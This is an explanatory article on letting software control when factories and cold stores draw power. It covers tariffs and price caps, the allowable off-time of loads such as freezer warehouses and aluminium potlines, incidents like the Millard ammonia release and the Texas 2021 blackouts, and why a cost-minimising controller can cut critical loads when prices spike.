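# Autonomous Control of Industrial Power Use: Safety Risks, Limits and Override

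## What it means to let software control a site's power

Autonomous control of industrial power use means letting software decide when the machines in a factory, warehouse or heating plant draw electricity, and carry out those decisions itself. The software may start an electric boiler when power is cheap, pause a refrigeration plant when it is expensive, charge a battery overnight and, in some products, buy and sell electricity. Plants automated their machines long ago, but tying that automation to the price of electricity, which can change every quarter of an hour, is newer.

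A load is any equipment that draws electricity, or the power it draws. Many loads can stop for an hour with no harm beyond some lost output. A load is critical if losing power leads, sooner or later, to injury, spoiled goods, damaged equipment or the loss of an essential service. A kilowatt-hour costs the same for both kinds of load, so the price doesn't show which loads are safe to turn off. Most of the safety questions about this software arise from that.

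### How a site pays for power

The simplest contract is a fixed tariff, which charges the same price per kilowatt-hour at all times, so a site saves nothing on energy by moving its consumption from one hour to another. Larger sites usually also pay a peak-demand charge, based on their highest average power in any one metering interval (a quarter of an hour in Germany). *Ganzheitliche Energetische Betriebsoptimierung* (Langerbein, 2026) describes a German site that bought 1.4 million kilowatt-hours from the grid for €317,000. Its highest quarter-hour average was 543 kW, which at €210 per kilowatt cost about €114,000, more than a third of the bill. Langerbein estimates that a battery would cut the peak to 341 kW and the bill to €244,750, even though the site would buy slightly more energy.

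The site in that example had a spot contract, so its energy price followed the spot market, where electricity is traded for delivery the next day or the same day. Sites do most of their planning around day-ahead prices, which an auction sets for every interval of the following day and which are known the afternoon before. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Software start-up aims to take the heat out of industrial energy bills* (2026), Europe's coupled day-ahead market moved from hourly to 15-minute delivery intervals in October 2025, which makes 96 prices a day. Intraday trading continues closer to delivery and lets buyers correct their purchases as forecasts of wind, sun and demand change. Any remaining difference between the energy a party traded and the energy it used is settled at the imbalance price, which nobody knows in advance and which can be far from the day-ahead price. Many sites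 leave intraday trading and imbalance settlement to their supplier, but a site whose software trades for itself takes on both.

Switching off equipment during a price spike can save a lot of money. *Energy-Aware Model Predictive Control for Batch Manufacturing System Scheduling* (2025) simulates a factory whose power price jumps from $0.031 to $0.725 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, a 500 kW load costs about $16 an hour normally and about $363 an hour during the spike. If the machine can do the same work later in the day at the normal price, each hour of work moved saves nearly $350. In the simulation, the controller cut processing rates sharply during the expensive hours and still met the daily production target. The same calculation would apply if the 500 kW ran the compressors of a frozen-food warehouse, but heat would keep entering the warehouse while they were off.

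Price signals can also conflict. Software that moves every flexible machine into the cheapest quarter-hour may set a new annual peak in demand. At Langerbein's €210 per kilowatt, an extra 100 kW of peak costs €21,000, which would cancel the savings from many nights of cheap power.

### Orders, contracts and a site's own choice

Price is only one reason to cut a load. When generation falls short, a grid operator may order load shedding, which deliberately cuts power to some loads to prevent a wider blackout. The site cannot refuse, and if the operator opens a breaker upstream, everything behind it loses power, including critical loads. Under a demand-response contract, the site agrees in advance to reduce its draw by a stated amount when the grid operator or an intermediary calls for it. The site earns money for being available, for the reduction, or for both. If it ignores a call, it typically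 forfeits payment and may owe a penalty.

A site that voluntarily adjusts its power use to the price has no obligation to anyone to maintain the change. If a cold store warms faster than expected, the site can restart the compressors and lose little more than the expected saving. That freedom to back out matters a great deal for safety, but it is easy to miss because the common terms are used loosely. People also say "load shedding" when a plant cuts machines to avoid a high price, and "demand response" for almost any change that follows a price.

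### From the compressor to the market account

A cold store makes the layers of control easy to see. *Holding the Cold* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaporators in each room pass heat from the air to a refrigerant, which boils. Compressors pressurise the vapour, and condensers then release the heat outdoors. Compressors use about 70% of the energy in industrial refrigeration, so they are the obvious machines to stop when power is expensive.

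Sensors, the bottom layer, report room temperatures, refrigerant pressure and the current each motor draws. The next layer is the local controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a rugged computer that runs a fixed program in a loop. It starts and stops machines and moves valves to hold a setpoint, the target value for a quantity such as room temperature. Machines have their own timing rules. For example, a compressor that has just started must keep running for a minimum time, because repeated switching damages it. The minimum was 60 minutes for one of the compressors that Chen and colleagues modelled.

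The supervisory controller comes next. It chooses setpoints and on/off commands for the local controllers, which handle the details. Autonomous software normally works at this level. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt where software issues commands every 180 seconds to two gas-fired heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. These commands overwrite the PLC's standard supervisory rules, but the PLC still runs the pumps, the valves and the basic temperature control. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted band (45 to 85 °C when the factory is producing), the standard rules take over until the temperature recovers. Engineers call this kind of backup a fallback controller.

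The top level is the market account, through which someone buys and sells the site's electricity. Traditionally, staff in a separate office did this trading. Some newer products connect the account to the supervisory controller, so one program decides to run a boiler, runs it and buys its power.

Supervisory software can stop a compressor without controlling it directly. Suppose a freezer room is at −24 °C and the software raises the setpoint to −18 °C. Because the room is now colder than its target, the local controller keeps the compressors off, possibly for hours. Every layer has worked as it should, but the room has had no cooling. Whether that is harmless depends on how long the goods can go without it.

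### Four kinds of control software

The oldest kind of software control is the fixed price rule, which stops a machine above one price and restarts it below another. An engineer can read such a rule in a minute and test every branch of it. But it covers only what someone thought to write down. A bare price threshold works the same way whether the store is warm or cold, and whether the price spike lasts fifteen minutes or five hours. *Regelbasierte Energiekostenoptimierung industrieller Kälteversorgungssysteme durch Reaktion auf volatile Strompreise* (von Hayn, 2025) is a doctoral dissertation on more elaborate rules, with brewery cooling systems as the example.

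Model predictive control replaces the list of rules with a mathematical model of the plant. The controller takes forecasts of prices and of disturbances such as the weather, searches for the cheapest sequence of actions over the coming hours, carries out the first action, then measures the plant and plans afresh. For a building's heating and cooling, *Online Optimization for Controlling HVAC Systems* (2026) gives a version in which the controller minimises, in outline,

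$$\sum_{k} \big( \gamma_{\rm trk}\cdot \text{temperature error}_k + \gamma_{\rm ctrl}\cdot \text{control effort}_k + \gamma_{\rm price}\cdot \text{energy cost}_k \big)$$

over the time steps $k$ of the forecast. The three weights $\gamma$ fix how much comfort is worth in money. Separate constraints keep the predicted temperature between a minimum and a maximum and the equipment within its capacity. The savings can be real without any saving of energy. In *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (2025), a field study, the controller heated water between 2 and 4 in the morning and stayed off during the evening price spike. Cost per litre came out 27.9% lower than with a hybrid water heater, although energy use per litre was slightly higher. (The two heaters were different machines, so control alone may not explain the whole difference.)

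All of this depends on the model. Chen and colleagues treat extra cold in a warehouse as a leaking inventory, with a retention factor for the share that remains after each minute. With a factor of 0.999, about 94% of the stored cold remains after an hour, but with 0.99 only about 55% does. A controller that assumes 0.999 in a building where the factor is really 0.99 will badly overestimate how long the compressors can stay off.

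A reinforcement learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the highest numerical reward, so it does not have to plan at each step. Pi, Fan and Xu (2025), in *Electric Arc Furnaces Scheduling under Electricity Price Volatility with Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on data from steel furnaces and New York electricity prices and obtained around 90% of the profit of a schedule with perfect knowledge of future prices. Lademann and colleagues made a rarer comparison, between simulation and a physical plant. In 90 simulated days, their learned controller ran the heating network at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the fixed rules. In three days at the real factory, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and it fell short of the required supply temperature by 3.5 kelvin, against 1.1 for the fixed rules. The factory test is weak evidence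 about cost because it lasted only three days and the starting conditions differed, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. The controller also did not exploit the changing electricity price in either setting, partly, the researchers think, because it received no forecasts.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, reads instructions and plant data and then calls other software to act. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reserve the term for systems that use such a model as a central component for interpreting the situation, deciding and acting, so a chatbot that only explains a dashboard doesn't qualify. They reviewed 88 publications and placed 75% of the systems at the prototype or early validation stage; only 9.1% came with evidence oriented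 towards deployment. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, report live trials on a working air-handling test plant in South Korea, where agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

Commercial products often mix these kinds, and the label "AI" gives little indication of which one controls the power. Autopilot, from the Finnish company Intergrid, uses machine learning for forecasts and AI agents for monitoring, but Intergrid's chief executive, Olli Kangas, has said that the core operations rely heavily on fixed rules, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

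### Four degrees of authority

How the software chooses an action is separate from how much authority it has to act. Suppose a cold store faces a spike in electricity prices at 5 p.m. If the software can only recommend, it advises pausing the compressors, and an operator who agrees pauses them by hand. If it can act after approval, it prepares the command and sends it once the operator has signed off. If it can act unless vetoed, it announces the pause and goes ahead at 5 p.m. if nobody has objected. If it can act alone, it pauses the compressors, and the operator may learn of it from the log.

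The biggest difference in autonomy is between software that needs an operator's approval to act and software that acts unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator is busy, asleep or looking at another screen, the first does not act and the second does. Requiring approval can also fail, because people confirm actions they have not checked. The right degree of autonomy may also differ between actions. An owner could reasonably let software heat a water tank at night without approval but require a signature before it stops a freezer.

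A program's complexity does not determine how much authority it has over a site's power. A simple price threshold wired directly to a production line acts without human approval, while a language model that drafts a schedule for the shift manager to enter only makes recommendations.

### What is in use

Much industrial equipment still runs without regard to the price of electricity. *Flexibilisierung von Kälteversorgungssystemen*, a report from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, attributes 14% of Germany's electricity use to cooling and cites an estimate that flexible operation could cut the cost of that electricity by 35 to 54%. It finds, however, that few cooling systems run flexibly in practice. Wilke (2026), in *Industrielle Energieflexibilisierung für Kühllager*, describes freezer warehouses that ran continuously, whatever the price of electricity, until his company, Flexality,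 began to control them. EM-Power's *Ice-Cold Savings* (2025), a start-up profile, reports that Flexality's software cuts energy costs by 20% on average but gives no supporting data.

Genan, a tyre recycler, uses Ndustrial's software to stop production when the electricity price passes a set threshold, which is the simplest form of price response. ABB's undated *AI-powered energy management helps industries outrun* describes this arrangement and reports that it saved Genan hundreds of thousands of dollars, but ABB is Ndustrial's commercial partner, so the savings figure is a vendor's claim. ABB calls the response automated but does not specify whether an operator confirms each stop. Tyre shredding is also among the easiest industrial loads to interrupt, since old tyres do not spoil.

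WHES OS, a Chinese energy management system from Weheng Intelligent Technology, is far more sophisticated. *How AI, energy empower each other across China* (闫, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes a plant manager telling the system in ordinary language that urgent orders were coming the next afternoon, that production should have priority, and that the batteries should charge on cheap morning power. The system produced a complete schedule within seconds. The report gives no error rate and no indication of whether anyone checked the schedule before it ran. It also mentions an AI trading agent at a battery station in Shandong province that predicts the gap between high and low prices with 95% accuracy, but that figure does not show how the agent trades or what happens when its forecast is wrong.

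Intergrid's Autopilot goes furthest in combining the layers. Tesi's *Teollisuuden energiaoperaatiot autonomisesti ympäri vuorokauden* (2026) describes it as controlling equipment and trading electricity autonomously around the clock at more than a hundred industrial plants in over five European countries. Tesi, a Finnish state-owned investment company, has a stake in Intergrid and is not a neutral source. Named customers include the food producers Snellman and Atria. MoveTheNeedle.news describes the engineers' role as supervisory. Intergrid reports double-digit percentage savings for typical customers but has declined to publish site-level data that would separate the effect of its software from that of new boilers and heat stores. According to Tesi, Autopilot already makes critical decisions autonomously in real time, and product development will now extend this ability to more complex operating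 environments.

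## Which loads can be switched off, and for how long

Software that stops machines to save money needs an allowable off-time for each load, which is how long the load can go without power before harm begins. A tyre shredder can stand idle for weeks. The lights over a busy forklift aisle have an allowable off-time of zero. The compressors of a cold store are a critical load, but they can usually stop for an hour without harm.

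The loads at a single site can span most of this range. *Development and Validation of Demand Response Quick Assessment Tool for Refrigerated Warehouses* (Yin, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes a warehouse in Southern California that shuts down its entire refrigeration plant during some demand-response events but leaves the lights on for safety. It also keeps charging its forklift batteries, because the forklifts work around the clock. A warehouse with enough spare batteries could charge them beforehand and switch the chargers off for the afternoon. Freezer warehouses have electric heaters under the floor to stop the ground from freezing. These heaters can stay off for hours, and California's building standards require them to be off during summer peak periods.

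Any fixed list of critical loads that the software must never switch off will be wrong some of the time, because whether a machine is safe to stop can change from day to day. A forklift charger, for example, is safe to stop only on days when spare batteries are available. For the compressors of a cold store, the answer varies even more, as a short calculation shows.

### A cold store with its compressors off

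For example, a frozen-food store might be at −22 °C on a day when it is 25 °C outside. Heat enters at 600 kW, and the compressors draw 400 kW of electricity to remove it. They can stay off only until the food warms to its limit of −18 °C.

The simplest model treats the whole store as one lump with a single temperature $T$. Heat flows in at a rate proportional to the gap between $T$ and $T_e$, the temperature the store would drift towards if the cooling never came back. Here $T_e$ is the outside temperature. (Lights and forklifts left running inside would push it higher.) If $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents and $K$ the heat-transfer coefficient, meaning the kilowatts of heat that enter for each degree of difference, then

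$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = K\,(T_e - T)$$

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially from its starting value $T_e - T_0$, with a time constant $\tau = C/K$:

$$T_e - T(t) = (T_e - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Setting $T(t)$ equal to the limit $T_{\max}$ and solving for $t$ gives the allowable off-time:

$$t = \tau \,\ln\!\left(\frac{T_e - T_0}{T_e - T_{\max}}\right)$$

In the example, 600 kW of heat enters across a temperature difference of 47 degrees, so $K$ is about 12.8 kW per degree. Suppose the store holds 20,000 tonnes of food and that warming a kilogram of it by one degree takes 1.9 kJ. Then $C$ is 38 million kJ per degree and $\tau$ is about 827 hours. The logarithm of 47/43 is 0.089, so the store stays within its limit for about 73 hours. With only 1,000 tonnes in the same building, $\tau$ falls to 41 hours and the refrigeration can stay off for only 3.7 hours.

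The starting temperature matters as much as the stock:

| Stock | Start at −25 °C | Start at −22 °C | Start at −19 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tonnes | 125 hours | 73 hours | 19 hours |
| 5,000 tonnes | 31 hours | 18 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 1,000 tonnes | 6.2 hours | 3.7 hours | 57 minutes |

The allowable off-time ranges from under an hour to five days for the same building, compressors and weather. A three-hour limit on stopping the compressors would be very cautious when the store is full, but would let food spoil when it is nearly empty and starts at −19 °C.

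Each pause can also shorten the next one. If the store with 1,000 tonnes switches off its compressors for two hours during a morning price spike, it warms by about 2.2 degrees. Unless the compressors have brought the temperature back down by the evening, they can stop for only about 1.7 hours during the next spike. The full store would have avoided the same 800 kWh of expensive electricity in the morning but warmed by only about 0.1 degrees.

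This is a continuous form of Chen and colleagues' leaking inventory. They separate the heat that would enter even with every room at its temperature limit from the extra heat that enters because the rooms are colder. In the example store, these are about 549 kW and 51 kW, so holding −22 °C instead of −18 °C adds roughly 9% to the cooling load. The extra cooling maintains a reserve for riding through price spikes, but an owner who wants to save energy has a reason to run the store close to its limit.

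The formula is easy to compute, but some inputs may be hard to get. The refrigeration controls measure temperature, but the tonnage is usually recorded in a separate stock-keeping system. Software without access to that system has to assume a tonnage or estimate it from how fast the store warmed during earlier pauses, and the estimate can be out of date if a large shipment has left since the last pause.

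### Where the temperature limit comes from

The −18 °C limit is law in the European Union, where Directive 89/108/EEC requires quick-frozen food to stay at or below that temperature at all points in the product. The directive permits brief rises of up to 3 degrees in transport and some leeway in local distribution and shop display cabinets, but gives cold stores no such allowance. A store that normally sits at exactly −18 °C therefore has no allowable off-time, because $T_0$ equals $T_{\max}$ and the logarithm is zero. This case is realistic, since Yin and colleagues give −18 to −20 °C as the usual setpoint range for freezer rooms.

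Such a store has to build up a reserve in advance by cooling below its normal setpoint, a practice called pre-cooling. The Regional Technical Forum, which advises power planners in the north-western United States, reports that freezers can typically lower their air temperature by 10 °F (5.6 °C) over ten hours, then cut their load for six to eight hours while the air warms again.

Many other goods have both an upper and a lower temperature limit. Insulin and many vaccines are labelled for storage at 2 to 8 °C, and freezing can ruin them. Fresh food stored near 0 °C can hardly be pre-cooled at all, because it would freeze. Yin and colleagues also list produce that should not be overcooled even briefly, including cucumbers, melons and tomatoes. A controller that ignored the lower limit when pre-cooling could damage these goods before it switched the compressors off.

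### Why some of the food warms sooner

The 73 hours in the example are based on the stock's average temperature, but the law applies to every point in the stock. Heat reaches different parts of a store at very different speeds, so the average is the wrong quantity to monitor.

The air warms first because it holds so little heat. If the example building contains 100,000 cubic metres of air, warming that air by four degrees takes only about 560 MJ, which 600 kW would deliver in 16 minutes. In practice the air takes longer to warm because it passes much of its heat to the food, but it still warms much faster than the food does.

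The outermost pallets warm next. Frozen food conducts heat slowly, with a thermal diffusivity of very roughly one millionth of a square metre per second. A temperature change takes a time of the order of $L^2$ divided by the diffusivity to spread through a distance $L$, or about 70 hours for half a metre. Over the first several hours, most of the heat therefore goes into the outer layers of each stack, whereas the lump model assumes that all 20,000 tonnes share it at once.

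Doors also make the heating uneven. According to Yin and colleagues, air leaking in from outdoors or from warmer rooms can account for as much as 80% of the heat load in a space, and that heat can collect in local hot spots. A pallet beside a loading door may pass its limit while the average temperature is still acceptable. Leakage also depends on how people behave. The Californian warehouse had no automatic roll-up doors, so during demand-response events an operator told staff to be careful about leaving doors open.

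The sensors may not detect any of this. A common design puts the temperature sensor directly behind the evaporator, where it measures the air returning from the room. That works while the fans are running. Once they stop, the sensor measures a pocket of still air that may not match the rest of the room. Yin and colleagues stress that this reading does not give the temperature of the product. They suggest keeping the fans at 30 to 40% of full speed to move air past the sensor, although this saves less electricity.

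### What warehouse tests have measured

Stops in practice are far shorter than 73 hours. With about 12 hours' notice for pre-cooling, RTF considers events of six to eight hours possible in freezers and two to four hours in coolers, which hold goods above freezing. It rates fruit, dairy and meat in coolers as typically poor candidates because they tolerate only a narrow temperature range. RTF describes its estimates of how much load sites can cut as very rough.

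The warehouse that Yin and colleagues tested stored about 1,600 tonnes of that sort of product, fresh fruit and dairy kept at 38 to 39 °F (3 to 4 °C). On 16 March 2015, the refrigeration plant pre-cooled the warehouse from 3 a.m., and at noon the compressors stopped for two hours. Nine wireless probes around one zone recorded an average air temperature rise of 1.5 °F (0.8 °C), which closely matched the researchers' simulation.

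The reduction in power was harder to measure. The simulation predicted 157 kW. Compared with average consumption over the previous four days, the measured reduction was about 105 kW, and the highest figure the researchers give for the test is 126 kW. The measurement comes close to 157 kW only when compared with the two days after the test, when the compressors happened to work much harder. This ambiguity affects payment more than safety, because payment under a demand-response contract depends on a reduction that nobody can observe directly.

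The test provides encouraging but narrow evidence of safety. It took place in mild weather, so less heat entered the building, and the goods arrived about 5 °F colder than the warehouse air, which helped to cool it. The probes measured air temperature, and the engineers who had started the event remotely watched the readings throughout. The result supports a two-hour stop under human supervision after nine hours of pre-cooling. It gives little guidance for a hot August afternoon with the doors in frequent use, though summer afternoons are a likely time for price spikes.

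### When the limit is a cliff

A cold store left off for ten minutes too long gets slightly too warm, and the damage grows gradually. Aluminium smelters have a much sharper limit. A smelter sends a very large current through a long row of pots, called a potline. Each pot holds molten aluminium beneath a bath of molten salt at around 960 °C. The current separates the metal from its ore and keeps everything liquid. If the current stops for long enough, the pots freeze solid, and restarting them can take months.

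According to the *Final Report* (2017) by AEMO, Australia's electricity market operator, a transmission line fault cut off the Portland aluminium smelter's entire load of 473 MW in Victoria at 00:16 on 1 December 2016. Supply was available again at 03:30, three hours and 14 minutes later, but the smelter was not ready to take it until 04:47. Metal cooled and solidified in more than 200 pots, according to AlCircle's *Alcoa starts 2017 with uncertainty over Portland smelter and Suralco shut down*. Three weeks later the plant was running at less than 30% of capacity, according to its owner Alcoa, quoted in Mining Weekly's *Alcoa says Australia aluminium smelter running at 30% capacity*. It did not return to full production until October 2017, according to Engineering News' *Portland back to full capacity*.

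The same smelter lost power again in November 2019 and fared much better. According to AEMO's *Preliminary Report Non-Credible Separation Event South Australia* (2019), supply returned two hours and 48 minutes after the interruption, and the first major potline load returned after about three and a half hours. The site was back near its normal load within 12 hours. Together, the two outages suggest that Portland's allowable off-time is between three and a half and five hours. This estimate is rough because the pots may not have been equally hot or full on the two nights.

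The 77 minutes in 2016 between the return of supply and the smelter's readiness to use it are easy to overlook. Restart time uses up allowable off-time just as the stop itself does, so a planned stop is acceptable only if

$$\text{planned stop} + \text{time to restart} + \text{safety margin} < \text{allowable off-time}$$

The first term can also turn out longer than planned. The Portland smelter normally had a second supply line, but it was out of service for work the smelter had arranged and was due back that afternoon. About 0.4 seconds after the fault, an automatic protection scheme made the final disconnection because the neighbouring state of South Australia had suddenly begun to supply the smelter. AEMO found that the scheme worked as designed. The disconnection could have been brief, but it became a disaster because power could not be restored in time. For software that pauses a potline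 to save money, the state of the supply lines is therefore as relevant as the temperature of the pots.

### Why "off" may not be a safe state

With many machines, an operator who is unsure what is happening can switch everything off. This works if off is a safe state, meaning one the plant can enter and stay in without harm. A cold store or a potline can stay off safely only for a while, and restarting it brings its own hazards.

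The milder hazard is a surge in demand after a pause, when all the evaporators and compressors run hard at once to remove the accumulated heat. Yin and colleagues show a warehouse whose demand jumped to nearly 350 kW immediately after an event, against a daily average of about 160 kW. Such a surge can set a new billing peak. Restarting the fans in stages lowers the peak but keeps the food warm for longer. Yin and colleagues give the food priority when the two aims conflict.

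Restarting a refrigeration plant can also be physically dangerous, as it was at Millard Refrigerated Services in Theodore, Alabama, in August 2010. *Key Lessons for Preventing Hydraulic Shock in Industrial Refrigeration Systems* (2015), from the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, describes the sequence of events. The plant used ammonia as its refrigerant. Frost builds up on evaporator coils, so the control system periodically defrosts them by shutting off the cold liquid ammonia and sending in hot, high-pressure ammonia gas. The system must then release that pressure slowly before cooling resumes.

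The plant lost power for more than seven hours on the afternoon before the accident. After the power came back, an operator trying to fix equipment problems cleared an alarm by hand, which reset the control system while a blast freezer was defrosting. A programming error then let the system skip the bleed step and go straight back to cooling. Hot gas met cold liquid in the same pipe and condensed to about a thousandth of its volume. Liquid rushed in to fill the space, and the shock burst a 12-inch pipe on the roof and part of an evaporator indoors.

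About 14.6 tonnes of ammonia escaped. The cloud drifted a quarter of a mile across a canal to a site where more than 800 contractors were working on the clean-up of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. 153 people reported exposure, hospitals admitted 32 of them, and four needed intensive care. The leak inside the building contaminated 8 million pounds of poultry and packaging.

The programming error had gone unnoticed because the normal defrost sequence always bled the coil first, and only an interruption during defrosting exposed it. This matters for price-driven control because software that pauses a plant whenever power is expensive interrupts it far more often than power cuts do, so it has more chances to trigger such a flaw. A planned pause is gentler than a blackout, since the control system stays powered and the software can wait until no coil is defrosting, if it has been programmed to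 check. CSB recommends programming the system to bleed, on restart, any coil that was defrosting before an outage. Such a rule belongs among the safeguards outside the supervisory controller.

Once the ammonia was leaking, however, switching off would have been the right response. Employees wanted to keep refrigeration running in the rest of the plant, so they went up to the roof to close valves around the leak. Meanwhile, other evaporators kept feeding ammonia into the broken pipe. CSB concludes that pressing the emergency stop would have made the release significantly smaller. The food could have gone without cooling for some time, but the people downwind needed the pumps to stop at once. The plant needed a careful restart in the morning and an immediate shutdown shortly afterwards, so a single rule such as "when in doubt, switch off" or "never stop the refrigeration" would have failed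 at one of those moments.

### Critical loads enrolled as interruptible

In the cases so far, the harm from leaving a load off too long falls on the site itself, except at Millard, where it also reached people downwind. The owner therefore has a reason to get the allowable off-time right. That incentive is weaker when most of the harm falls on others, as in Texas in February 2021.

During a severe winter storm in February 2021, so many power stations failed that grid operators ordered load shedding through rotating blackouts. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 died, most from causes connected to the outages, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US federal energy regulator and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards. Many of the power stations burned natural gas, and the wells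 and processing plants that supplied it needed electricity to run. Cutting power to these wells and plants reduced the fuel supply, which reduced generation and forced further cuts.

Some of these gas facilities had volunteered to be cut off. At least one gas producer had enrolled what it called its "high-electric demand, low-production facilities" in a demand-response programme run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The producer had little to lose from an interruption because these facilities yielded little gas. FERC and NERC inferred from their sample that other producers could have done the same. UT News' *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact* reports that University of Texas researchers found 67 electricity meters that were in the fuel supply chain for power stations and also enrolled in a separate emergency programme, which ERCOT used on 15 February.

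Other facilities lost power because nobody had listed them as critical. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from the blackouts. This may be partly because the form for claiming protected status excluded "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers.

The power cuts were not the main reason that gas ran short. Production had begun to fall days earlier as wells and equipment froze, and FERC and NERC describe the cuts as only a partial cause of the later decline. But the enrolment error, unlike the weather, was avoidable. The grid could probably have done without the same facilities for hours on a mild day, but during the storm each hour without them made the shortage worse, and no measurement at the site would have shown this.

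FERC and NERC recommended barring critical gas facilities from demand response and protecting them from blackouts. They limited this to critical facilities because many of the gas industry's other loads can stop without affecting any power station. They also recommended further study of how to determine which facilities are critical.

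## Why a cost-minimising controller may switch off the wrong load

A controller that minimises cost can cut a critical load even when its code, sensors and forecasts all work properly. The argument has three premises:

- The controller picks the actions that give the lowest value of a cost somebody has written down.
- The harm from losing a load is missing from that cost, or enters it as a penalty of limited size.
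- Electricity prices can rise far above the range the engineers had in mind when they chose the penalty.

If all three hold, then at some price causing the harm is the cheapest option, and the controller will choose it. The logic is sound, so a cold store owner's level of concern should depend mostly on the numbers and on how real controllers count the harm.

### The threshold price

Say the penalty is $w$ euros per degree-hour, where a degree-hour is one degree above the limit for one hour. If the compressors stay off for an hour while the store is $v$ degrees too warm, the penalty is $w \cdot v$. Compressors that would have drawn $P$ megawatts save $p \cdot P$ in that hour at an electricity price of $p$. Staying off is therefore cheaper whenever the price exceeds

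$$p^* = \frac{w\,v}{P}$$

For the example cold store, whose compressors draw 0.4 MW, a penalty of €500 per degree-hour and a violation of 2 °C give a threshold of €2,500 per megawatt-hour. At an ordinary price of €100 per megawatt-hour, the compressors cost €40 an hour to run, far less than the penalty of €1,000 an hour for being 2 °C too warm. An engineer who tested the controller only at ordinary prices would have little reason to doubt the controller.

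The threshold depends on the later electricity price and the weather. The plant has to remove the heat eventually, so stopping the compressors saves only the difference between the price now and the price when the plant catches up. If catching up costs €100 per megawatt-hour, the threshold becomes €2,600. Cold weather raises it much more. At 0 °C outside, the compressors need only about 187 kW to hold −22 °C, so stopping them saves less and the threshold for the same violation is about €5,300.

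The threshold is far lower for a store that has only just reached its limit. The saving starts at the full rate in the first minute, whereas the violation starts at zero and grows as the food warms. Let $\eta$ be the heat removed per unit of electricity (1.5 in the example) and $C$ the heat capacity of the contents. In $t$ hours the store warms by about $\eta P t / C$, so its average violation is half that. Setting the penalty equal to the saving gives

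$$p^*(t) \approx \frac{w\,\eta\,t}{2C}$$

With 1,000 tonnes of stock, $C$ is about 0.53 MWh per degree, and an hour's stop that begins at the limit pays off when electricity costs more than about €700 per MWh. For a quarter-hour stop, the threshold is about €180. It falls towards zero as the stop gets shorter, so a per-degree penalty can never fully prevent the controller from exceeding the limit. The excess may be tiny (the store with 20,000 tonnes would warm by 0.05 °C in an hour), but the EU's −18 °C rule makes no allowance for it in cold stores.

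### How high prices go

The German day-ahead price peaked at €994.19 per megawatt-hour on 3 December 2026, during the dark, windless weather that Germans call a *Dunkelflaute* (Enkhardt, 2026, *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*). The price for the peak-load hours was €786.69, and the daily average was €558.05, the highest since autumn 2022. A month earlier, German prices had passed €600 in some quarter-hours. Brendel and Wertz (2026), in *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses*, quote an analyst who expected similar episodes until at least mid-January.

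These prices are well below €2,500, so none of them would have led the controller to keep the example store 2 °C too warm. European prices came closer to that figure in August 2022, when a spike triggered an automatic increase in the cap on day-ahead prices, which the Austrian power exchange EXAA announced in *Harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC to be set to +5,000 EUR/MWh* (2022). The trigger was 60% of the cap, which was then €4,000, so a price somewhere in the coupled market must have passed €2,400.

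Today's caps allow much higher prices. The day-ahead cap is €4,000 under *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026), a decision by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. The intraday cap is €9,999, according to ACER's *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single intraday coupling* (2026).

*Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026), by the national regulator AER, reports that South Australia had half-hour prices between A$3,836 and A$20,300, the market cap at the time, on 21 and 22 June 2026. Cold weather had raised demand while wind output was very low, network limits restricted imports, and the state's batteries were running down. AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, raised the cap to A$23,200 from 1 July.

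For the example store at 0.4 MW and a 2 °C violation, the penalty has to exceed these amounts to outweigh each price:

| Price | Per megawatt-hour | Penalty needed per degree-hour |
|---|---|---|
| German day-ahead peak, December 2026 | €994 | €199 |
| EU day-ahead cap | €4,000 | €800 |
| EU intraday cap | €9,999 | €2,000 |
| South Australian peak, June 2026 | A$20,300 | A$4,060 |
| Australian cap since July 2026 | A$23,200 | A$4,640 |

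Extreme prices are rare, and their frequency varies a lot. AER reports that half-hour prices passed A$5,000 in every region of the Australian market on 12 June 2025, but that the number of half-hour prices above A$3,000 fell from 83 in the second quarter of 2025 to 6 in the same quarter of 2026. A controller may run for a year without the price exceeding its threshold, and operators would then have little evidence of what it will do when the price does.

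A penalty set just above the cap can also become too low when the cap rises. Under ACER's rules, the day-ahead cap rises by €500 if prices pass 70% of it in at least two intervals, on at least two different days within 30 days. The increase takes effect about four weeks later. A matching rule lowers the price floor. After very low prices in late April and on 1 May 2026, the floor went from −€500 to −€600, according to NEMO Committee's *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026). Negative prices can lead the controller to run the compressors too much. At −€600 the example compressors would earn €240 an hour for running, enough to offset a penalty of €500 per degree-hour for overcooling by nearly half a degree. In a room of fresh produce stored close to freezing, overcooling could do more damage than undercooling.

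### How controllers count the harm

The threshold calculation applies best to model predictive control. A reinforcement learning controller only approximates the minimum cost, and it may behave in ways that no formula predicts when the price is far outside its training data. A fixed price rule does not minimise cost, but a badly chosen one can stop the same compressors.

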